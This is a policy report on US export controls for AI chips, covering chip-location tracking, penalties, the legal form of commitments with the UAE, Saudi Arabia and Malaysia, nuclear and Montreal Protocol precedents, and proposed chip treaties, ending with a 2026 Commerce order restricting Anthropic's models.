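Nvidia long resisted building controls into its products. In August 2025 it argued that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This objection is strong against a hidden switch that can disable a chip but much weaker against a system that only reports the chip's location, although any added software gives attackers another possible target.

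On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia wants the software to help combat smuggling. A program on the operator's servers sends readings to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

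The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it runs on three generations of chips but cannot cryptographically confirm the identity of the oldest, which includes the H100. Nvidia has set no deadline for installation and has not explained exactly how it will establish where chips are during a US audit. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for a customer that refuses to cooperate.

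Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of locating exported AI chips, and would require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

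The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the measure in March 2026, calling it untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could certainly do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its November announcement weakens the association's objection.

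According to Infobae, the bill accepts inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip itself. A sworn statement adds little, because a smuggler's customer has usually signed one already. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest of the three, so the Commerce Department would have little reason to accept either of the others. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip, but Foster plans to propose that next year, with a system that requires each advanced chip to confirm it has a license before it connects.

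The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the Senate has passed but the House has not, would rely on insiders instead. Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A technician who reported seeing servers removed at night could earn millions, and that incentive may reveal more than requiring the employer to sign another form. But the technician would probably live in the host state, where an American ban on retaliation offers little protection.

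### The penalties

A validated end user that broke the framework's rules could have lost its approval in one country or worldwide, and BIS could have refused it further licenses. BIS can still refuse licenses, put a company on the Entity List or remove it from the UAE's list of approved entities.

Violators can also face fines and prison under US law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The seller in an illegal $100 million sale could therefore be fined $200 million. Willful violations carry a maximum fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A company can also be liable for causing or aiding someone else's violation, a point made in a June 2026 Senate Banking Committee letter to Nvidia.

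For a foreign operator, losing access to future chips is usually a more credible threat than a fine or prosecution. A fine is difficult to collect from a company without American assets, and prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without either. Megaspeed and the other listed companies now need a license for everything covered by US export regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

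### Who decides that there has been a breach

Prosecutors must convince an American judge and jury to win a criminal case, but the government can impose the other penalties without such approval. The committee that listed Megaspeed consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The same government therefore writes the rule, investigates the company and decides whether to cut it off. Alibaba has promised to pursue "all legal avenues", but it would be challenging a judgment about future risk, which is hard to disprove.

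The same committee can withdraw an approval. In September 2025, BIS announced that it had removed the Chinese chip-making subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from an older VEU program (BIS, 2025). It did so even though both companies are based in South Korea, a U.S. ally that was one of the framework's 18 favored partners.

The United States has reasons to judge breaches itself rather than leave them to a tribunal. A tribunal might take years to rule, and chips can leave the host country in a day. Some of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies that would not show it to foreign judges. The United States also has no general duty to sell its technology to anyone.

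Enforcement can depend on diplomacy as much as on conduct. Before the Megaspeed decision, Commerce had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. According to Reuters reporting in HeadTopics, it had held back more than 100 Chinese companies that officials considered security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. By May 2026 it had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. A host state under pressure to track down a few thousand diverted chips could reasonably question the difference in treatment, but it has nowhere to bring a complaint.

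The UAE also has no remedy if the supply stops. If BIS lets G42's approval lapse in April 2027, the UAE cannot ask a neutral body to decide whether G42 broke a rule, or claim compensation for an empty data center. It could delay some of its promised investment in the United States, but Washington could then hold back the next chips.

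## The legal form of today's commitments and the treaty precedents

If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the UAE's options will depend on what kind of promise the United States made. A treaty would give the UAE a legal claim that a regulation BIS wrote under US law does not. The two governments have published too little of their agreement for outsiders to be sure how much of it is binding.

### Four legal forms

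The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A document called a framework or a memorandum can therefore be a treaty if the governments meant to bind themselves. US law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. Presidents can also make binding executive agreements, either with authority from Congress or under their own constitutional powers. For the other country, an executive agreement is as binding as a treaty.

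In a political declaration, governments state what they intend to do without accepting a legal duty. The wording usually shows whether a text is binding. Binding texts tend to use "shall" and specify when they enter into force, while declarations tend to use words such as "intend" and "endeavor".

| Form | Who is bound | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty approved by the Senate | The states that joined it | Those states together; one can usually withdraw after giving notice | The injured state can claim compensation or, if the breach is serious, suspend its own duties |
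| Binding executive agreement | The same, under international law | The same, and the US Senate need not approve a change | The same |
| Political declaration | No one, legally | Any participant, for its own part | Criticism, loss of trust or withdrawal of favors |
| Condition in domestic law | Exporters and recipients | The government that wrote it | Fines, prison or loss of supply under that law |

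A binding promise is not always easier to enforce. An international court can rule on a breach only if both states have accepted its authority, and many agreements provide only for talks to settle disputes. But a state cannot excuse a breach by citing its domestic law. If the United States had promised the UAE chips in a treaty, BIS could still block a shipment by changing its regulations, but the UAE would have a claim against the United States.

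### The UAE and Saudi instruments

The July 2026 rule for the UAE is a condition in domestic law, although BIS linked it to an international commitment. In the Federal Register, BIS described license-free chip access as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE, but cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for the rule. If the framework had obliged the United States to supply chips, BIS would have had good reason to say so.

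The framework looks like a political commitment because the public summaries use the loose language of a declaration. But BIS wrote that the two countries "entered into" it, a phrase common in binding agreements, and the unpublished full text could contain firmer duties.

The UAE's intergovernmental assurance agreement, also unpublished, is harder to classify. It may be the binding agreement that Microsoft cited when it invested in G42, but outsiders cannot tell who the parties are. If it binds the two governments to each other, the UAE could breach international law by letting G42's security decline. If it imposes duties only on the companies, it is closer to a contract.

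Saudi Arabia's position is similar. In November 2025 it signed an AI partnership with the United States that the White House called a memorandum of understanding, a title governments often use for non-binding texts. The two governments have not published this text either. Humain's permission to buy chips comes from US licensing, so BIS can change the terms without Saudi consent.

Members of Congress may know more than the public, because US law has required the State Department since 2023 to send Congress significant non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. The Diffusion Framework would have raised the same questions, because BIS did not specify the legal form of the government-to-government arrangement it required.

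### Malaysia's trade agreement as a test

The United States has also put export-control promises into trade agreements, including one with Malaysia that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on October 26, 2025. *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) is written as binding, with "shall" throughout and a clause on entry into force.

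Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them. Malaysia must also cooperate to restrict its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List. These duties fall on the state and go much further than Malaysia's own permit requirement for chip exports.

The text leaves open whether "in force" means the controls that existed at signing or whatever controls the United States has at any time. Under the broader reading, BIS could create new duties for Malaysia by publishing a rule. Malaysia would then have had to align with the November 2026 limit on remote access, although the text gives it no vote on such changes.

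The American commitment is weaker. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" take this into account when it applies its export controls. Malaysia could therefore fulfill all its duties without gaining a right to any chips.

Enforcement is similarly loose. There is no tribunal, and a party that believes the other has broken the agreement can take action under its domestic law after seeking consultations "when practicable". Either side can leave with 180 days' notice. The United States can also terminate the agreement and bring back higher tariffs if Malaysia makes a trade deal with a third country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail.

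These terms do not yet apply because Malaysia has not ratified the agreement. It was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures. On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's worldwide tariffs did not authorize them. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the basis for the whole deal, since Malaysia had made its concessions in return for relief from those tariffs.

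Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on March 15. His government retracted the statement the next day and reconfirmed it a day later, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. But RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, found that neither government had produced a written notice of termination. The agreement had been signed but not ratified, and it had not been formally ended.

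Both sides have since used the agreement, even though Johari had called it void. In July, the United States set a 10 percent tariff on Malaysian goods over forced labor. Malay Mail's *Trump's new 10pc tariffs on Malaysia, what's exempted and what comes next* (2026) explains that Malaysia qualified for that rate because it had committed in the agreement to ban imports made with forced labor. On November 25, US trade officials proposed tariffs of 18 to 25 percent over excess industrial capacity. Johari insisted that the agreement capped the total at 19 percent. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* quotes him as saying, "you promised us a 19% tariff rate".

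Washington may choose the higher tariff rate if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports that the final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027.

BIS put Malaysia on its November 2026 list of chip diversion risks despite Malaysia's signed promise. Its reason might be that Malaysia has not ratified the promise or has not done enough to keep it. But even if Malaysia had ratified it, the decision would still have been up to BIS, because the United States promised only that it "may" reward cooperation.

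Tying chip security to tariffs also exposes it to disputes unrelated to chips. A court ruling on emergency powers put Malaysia's export-control promise in doubt, although neither government had objected to that specific clause. The agreement was also unpopular in Malaysia, and even the trade minister acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided.

### The Pax Silica declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. The United States and six partners, including Japan and Singapore, signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35.

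The Pax Silica declaration is a clear example of a political text, in which the signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "believe". They "understand the importance of" cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technology, which leaves each government to choose its own policy. The closest they come to promising chips is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration creates no legal duties, so it has no clauses on entry into force, enforcement or withdrawal.

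The text is easy to join because it creates no legal duties. In June 2026, EU governments' representatives authorized the European Commission to sign it, which the Commission did that month. *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand. The objection has some force if political commitments later shape European law, but a text without legal duties also gives parliaments less to approve.

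The UAE joined Pax Silica in early 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, had by then held a first round of talks with Riyadh, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. He noted that the kingdom already had its own AI deal with Washington. Saudi Arabia was also not among the members named in June in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

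Ten participants, including the United States, the UAE and Qatar, went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026. The sensitive technologies they want to protect include goods, software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". Model weights would plausibly fit this definition. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), also provides for working groups on proposed subjects that include AI security and "safe harbors", which could eventually give favored places a special status. For now, the definition has no technical threshold, such as total processing performance (TPP), that a customs officer could use to determine which chips it covers.

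Membership in the initiative has not determined who gets chips. Unlike the Diffusion Framework, the initiative had no licensing requirements attached as of March 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Singapore, a founding signatory, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days later, BIS put Singapore on the same list of diversion risks as Malaysia. Qatar, which signed on the same day as Singapore, received approval for 300,000 chips the following week, but under a separate deal with Washington.

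### The UAE's nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE has already made a binding exchange with the United States over another sensitive technology, nuclear power. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with another government before American companies can export reactors, major reactor parts or nuclear fuel to it. Most of these "123 agreements" are binding executive agreements. An agreement that meets all the legal criteria takes effect after Congress has had 90 days of session to review it, unless Congress passes a law to block it.

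The criteria require the host government to guarantee that it will not use what it receives for weapons or any military purpose. It must protect nuclear material against theft and get American consent before passing anything to a third country, enriching supplied uranium or reprocessing used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are controlled because they can produce material for bombs as well as fuel for power plants. A country without nuclear weapons must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers.

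The UAE signed its agreement in May 2009, and it took effect that December for 30 years. Article 7 bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on its territory, even if the material comes from another country. US law did not require this ban. Arms-control specialists call it the "gold standard", the same phrase that Al Kaissi now uses for Core42's security system. The UAE also wrote the ban into its nuclear law in 2009 and created a regulator to enforce the law.

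| | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | Chip rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Both governments, with review by Congress | BIS |
| Duration | 30 years, unless one side gives a year's notice | No end date for most recipients, but BIS can amend the rule; G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 |
| The UAE's main duties | No enrichment or reprocessing; American consent for transfers; IAEA inspection | Conditions on recipients, but no separate duty on the state |
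| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | BIS and exporters |
| After a serious breach | The United States can stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied | BIS can withdraw the approval |
| If a neighbor gets better terms | The UAE can ask for talks on amending the agreement | No provision |

The provision in the last row protects the UAE from being held to a stricter bargain than its neighbors. If the United States gave another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons better terms, such as permission to enrich uranium, the UAE could ask to renegotiate. It has no comparable right if Qatar or Saudi Arabia receives better terms for chips.

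Even the nuclear agreement makes trade possible without requiring the United States to sell, and American exporters still need licenses for individual shipments. But if either government ended the agreement, its main restrictions would continue for as long as the supplied material remained in the UAE.

### Why the nuclear exchange has held

The UAE got the reactors it wanted. In December 2009 it hired a South Korean group to build four at Barakah, which now have a total capacity of about 5.6 GW, slightly more than the capacity planned for the AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The project still depended on US permission because the Korean design draws on American technology.

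The ban on enrichment was also a fairly small sacrifice for the UAE, because several countries sell reactor fuel. In 2012 the Emirati nuclear company signed supply contracts with six firms, including French and Russian ones, so the UAE did not become dependent on a single seller. With chips, however, it gave up Chinese equipment and came to rely more heavily on one supplier state.

Inspection by an outside body also helps, because the United States is then not the only judge of the facts. The UAE reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. An additional protocol, which the UAE had to bring into force before American exports could begin, lets inspectors ask to visit other places at short notice, usually 24 hours. If they find a violation, the agency's Board of Governors can refer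 it to the UN Security Council. The United States can still stop its own exports.

Nuclear inspections are possible because of the physical nature of the material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that amount in time. Chip inspectors have no agreed threshold of this kind.

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, they and other suppliers agreed on common export rules. A buyer that rejected American conditions therefore could not count on better terms from Moscow.

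The nuclear nonproliferation system has failed when a state was willing to accept the consequences. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspections gave other governments warning and evidence but could not make North Korea stop.

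### Where chips differ from reactors and uranium

Chip supply is far more concentrated than nuclear supply. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the body that grew out of the 1970s export rules. This makes conditions on chip sales easier to enforce, since few companies can undercut them. It also gives the United States less reason to bind itself, because countries that want the best AI chips have almost nowhere else to go, whereas those that dislike American nuclear terms can ask Russia, France or South Korea for a reactor.

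Chips also become outdated much faster than nuclear technology and materials. The Barakah reactors are designed to run for 60 years, and plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years. If the computing power used for leading training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold in five years. Any fixed chip threshold in a 30-year agreement would therefore soon be out of date. The right to demand equipment back would lose value just as quickly, because the United States would gain little from recovering five-year-old chips.

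But because chips go out of date quickly, the threat to stop future sales is stronger. A reactor needs new fuel about every 18 months, but a host can store enough to last for years. It can't stockpile chips in the same way because they soon become obsolete.

Remote use is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An inspector who finds all the uranium in place knows that no one has used it for a bomb elsewhere, but an inspector who finds all the chips in place can't rule out misuse, because customers can use them remotely. Chip inspectors would have to examine customers and computing jobs as well as hardware, and companies would resist that more than they would resist a count.

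Washington and Beijing also lack the kind of shared interest that produced the nuclear treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and mainly wanted to deny them to others. US chip controls are aimed at China, so Beijing has a strong reason to help a host state that wants to escape them. The two countries might still agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but that would be a different bargain from the UAE's current one.

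### Trade limits and delayed deadlines in the Montreal Protocol

A 123 agreement ties one buyer to one supplier, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how trade rules can bring nearly every country into a treaty. Its parties agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country outside the protocol could have undermined it by producing the chemicals more cheaply and selling them to other countries.

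Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol originally required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A 1990 amendment also required them to ban exports to non-parties from 1993. A country without its own factories therefore had to join or lose its legal supply from members, and a producer that stayed out lost most of its customers.

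The ban also covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Article 4 also required the parties to consider banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, like circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible, partly because no one can tell from a finished board how it was cleaned. AI models present the same problem, because a customs officer can find a chip in a server but cannot tell from a model which chips trained it.

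Under Article 4, a non-party that could show it was following the phase-out rules could trade as if it had joined. US chip controls generally offer Chinese companies no such exemption, because a license requirement based on where a company is headquartered applies regardless of how it behaves.

### What developing countries received

Article 5 gave developing countries ten more years to meet the deadlines if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Rich countries had to end most CFC use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

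The delay did not satisfy China and India, which refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, so donors do not control it alone. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to it.

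Article 5 also recognizes that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology that rich countries promised. If a country reports that it cannot comply because this help has fallen short, the other parties must consider its case at their next meeting and may not start proceedings against it in the meantime. The UAE and Malaysia have no similar protection. If the United States withheld chips after either country had tightened its laws, that country could not formally argue that this excused its own failure to comply.

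The parties can also update the protocol as the science changes. Experts review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every party without new ratifications. The parties used such adjustments to turn an initial 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. A chip agreement could need an even faster procedure, but binding updates without new ratifications suit a technology whose thresholds go out of date.

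### Why Montreal is an uneven model for chips

The chemical companies could profit from the phase-out by selling substitutes. Governments also shared the goal, since the ozone layer protects everyone. Host states, by contrast, want more chips, and a chip agreement would have to ration or supervise a product whose use is mostly harmless. Its members would also disagree about the danger. Critics of Chinese access see a military threat, while Beijing sees restrictions as an attempt to hold back its economy.

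Funding would also have to work differently. The UAE and Qatar can afford guards and auditors, and they want a dependable supply of chips. A poorer host state might need help paying for inspectors or a customs database. Extra time to comply is a less useful concession, because a country given ten years to introduce customer checks would leave a gap open for several generations of chips.

Air measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs without factory inspections. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. Diverted chips leave no comparable trace, and remote rental of chips is even harder to detect.

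Trade pressure worked under the Montreal Protocol because the main producers were parties to it. A chip arrangement without China would leave a large producer outside from the start. If Chinese chips catch up, the kind of trade rule that pushed governments to join the protocol could instead push host states to buy from Huawei.

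## Whether host-state duties could become treaty obligations

No treaty yet gives host states duties over AI chips, but researchers have proposed several agreements that would. Most of these proposals are meant to limit dangerous AI development everywhere by controlling chips. A host such as the UAE has a narrower interest in getting chips on terms that Washington cannot change alone.

### The proposed agreements

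The proposal closest to existing export controls is the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield outlined in 2024. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A host would also have to regulate the development of the most powerful models on its territory and track its chips. In return, its companies could buy chips in bulk. A state that lost this right could regain it by complying.

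Belfield expects members to get there in four phases:

- Chip makers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
- The registry becomes a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a diverted chip. Auditors check suppliers and data centers at random.
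- Members require security features in the chips themselves, such as location checks.
- Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency, including any that try to attract business as unregulated "compute havens".

The third phase could leave hosts more dependent than they are now. Belfield's list of features includes a processor that slows down or stops unless another party regularly renews its certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could shut down chips already installed in Abu Dhabi as well as block the next delivery. Belfield concedes that large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits.

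*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a plan that offers more to poorer states. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting them. The benefits could include subsidized access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash, and O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the package from the beginning. A central organization would write the standards, and members would put them into their own law. A member that failed inspections or reviews by other members could be expelled and lose access to the chips.

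*Chips for Peace* also briefly addresses the supplier's power. O'Keefe thinks allies may want "procedures that check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" as they come to rely on joint export controls, but he does not specify the procedures.

The strictest text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each party would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to give a technical body a register of its AI chip clusters, with the location, type and number of chips. Parties would announce any transfer of chips, even domestically, at least 14 days ahead, and could not destroy chips without oversight. The technical body could also ask them to move their chips into fewer, monitored sites.

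Fewer sites would make inspection easier but would worry a Gulf government that saw Iranian drones disable data centers in 2026. The register carries a similar risk, since an attacker could use the exact locations it lists to choose targets. The draft's commentary cites a precedent for keeping such information secret. In the START I arms treaty of 1991, the agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams was classified.

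Belfield's proposal would permit host states to buy chips, and O'Keefe's would give poorer members a share of the benefits. Neither author proposes requiring suppliers to approve a given number of chips or to give notice before stopping supply. Under the draft treaty, notice of transfers goes to the technical body, so a host would get no warning from it that its next delivery was in doubt.

### Testing the three duties

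The duties that Washington now places on operators fit a treaty to very different degrees.

| Duty | Definable without naming a rival | Checkable by a third party | Can apply to suppliers and hosts alike | Survives new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes, by the strength of attack a site must withstand | Mostly | Yes, if American sites meet the same standard | Yes, apart from the size at which it applies |
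| Customer checks | Yes for identifying customers, but hardly for deciding whom to refuse | Identity and quantity, yes; purpose, only partly | Yes, if American cloud companies make the same checks | Only with frequent updates to the computing limit |
| Ownership | Yes for disclosure, no for a required nationality | Shareholdings, yes; informal influence, rarely | Yes for disclosure | Yes |

### Security

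An article on security could read:

> Each party shall ensure that every covered data center on its territory can withstand the level of attack set in Annex A, and shall admit the agency's inspectors. No party shall seize chips, copy model weights or demand a customer's data, except under a published law and with the approval of an independent court.

The first sentence avoids naming China by describing attackers according to their abilities, as RAND's five security levels do. The second covers what an operator cannot promise on its government's behalf. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all nations have an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which is a reason most governments could accept.

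With neutral wording, the parties would still have to agree on how much protection to require. Protection against terrorists costs much less than protection against Chinese intelligence, and a host that does not regard China as a threat has little reason to pay for the difference.

Most of the verification techniques that Scher and Thiergart reviewed still need years of research, but inspectors with physical access often don't need them. Companies may resist that access. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen racks.

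The standard would have to apply in Virginia as well as Abu Dhabi, since stolen weights are equally useful wherever they come from. That would be difficult for the US government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order explicitly barred mandatory government licensing of advanced AI, which suggests little interest in binding rules at home.

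New chips would make any fixed definition of a "covered" data center obsolete, though not the requirements for guards or access controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 12,500 of the same chips in two years. The largest training runs also keep growing. A threshold set for today's leading models would soon cover many ordinary data centers, yet miss smaller ones that could by then train equally dangerous models. The parties would need to revise the annex at least once a year, and to do so without new ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol allows for chemicals already on its list.

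### Customer checks

A possible article on customers:

> Each party shall require operators to identify the ultimate owners of any customer that rents more computing power than the amount in Annex B, and to report the rental to a national authority. The authorities shall share these reports with the agency. No operator shall serve a customer that conceals its owners or appears on the list in Annex C.

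Most proposed agreements omit customer checks by computing providers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found such checks in only two, while seven included a registry of chip locations. Only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. A registry would not have caught INF Tech, the Shanghai startup that reportedly rented chips in Indonesia.

An international body could also detect large rentals that national regulators would miss. A customer that split its rental among eight countries, rather than among eight operators in one country, could stay below BIS's limit in each, and only someone who added up the national reports would notice.

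Annex C is the difficult part, because governments can agree to identify customers much more easily than they can agree on which ones to turn away. A list of terrorist groups would attract wide support but would not stop the Chinese companies that concern Washington. The parties could instead refuse large rentals to companies from any country outside the treaty. This would exclude Chinese companies without naming them, and China could end the exclusion by joining. Beijing would still understand that the rule was aimed at Chinese companies, and a host that trades heavily with China would have to enforce it.

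For enforcement, O'Keefe points to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose members assess each other's rules against money laundering. The comparison suits this duty because banks must also identify their customers. The FATF put the UAE on its "gray list" of countries under increased monitoring in 2022 and removed it in 2024 after reforms. A wealthy host can therefore respond to pressure from a group of governments, even though the FATF's recommendations are not a treaty. However, while bank inspectors can examine payments, data-center inspectors may have no right to see what a customer is computing.

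### Ownership

The duty on ownership needs the most rewriting:

> Each party shall require operators to disclose to the agency every owner, lender and supplier able to influence the management of a covered data center. Staff who control access to chips and customers' data shall take no instructions on that access from any shareholder or government, unless a court orders otherwise.

BIS's condition that G42 become a "U.S. company" could not go into a general treaty. Other countries also make essential parts of advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and they would have no reason to reserve data centers for American companies. Koopmanschap and Barten list no category that covers who owns the operator.

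A ban on government control would also fail, because it would exclude Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's QAI, and so the governments most eager for chips would refuse to sign. If it applied equally to the United States, it would raise questions about the U.S. government's stake in Intel and any stake it might take in Nvidia.

Disclosure is more realistic, and it would cover operators on both sides. The Emirati fund MGX would have to report its stake in xAI, which runs large data centers in the United States, just as a Chinese investor would have to report one in an Emirati operator. An agency could check these reports against company registers. The second sentence of the article would also make it a breach for a manager in Abu Dhabi to take a telephone call from Sheikh Tahnoon, but an agency would have far more trouble showing that this had happened, and probably only a whistleblower could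 prove it.

### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

These articles would mostly add to hosts' duties. The events of June 2026 show what hosts might want in exchange. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The license requirement for foreign users applied worldwide and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

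Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A warning from a US company prompted the letter, according to press accounts summarized by Mayer Brown. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

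Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which credits Anthropic with committing to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick then withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

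The legal basis was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

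The government could cite a real danger. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government's security finding a factual basis. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards before releasing it again. If a treaty had required six months' notice, foreign intelligence services might have had that long to exploit the flaw.

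The order did not affect chips, but a host could lose much of its business under a similar one even if it kept all its hardware. American companies are to fill most of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. If they ran restricted models there for foreign customers, the chips would still work, but such an order would stop those customers from using the models.

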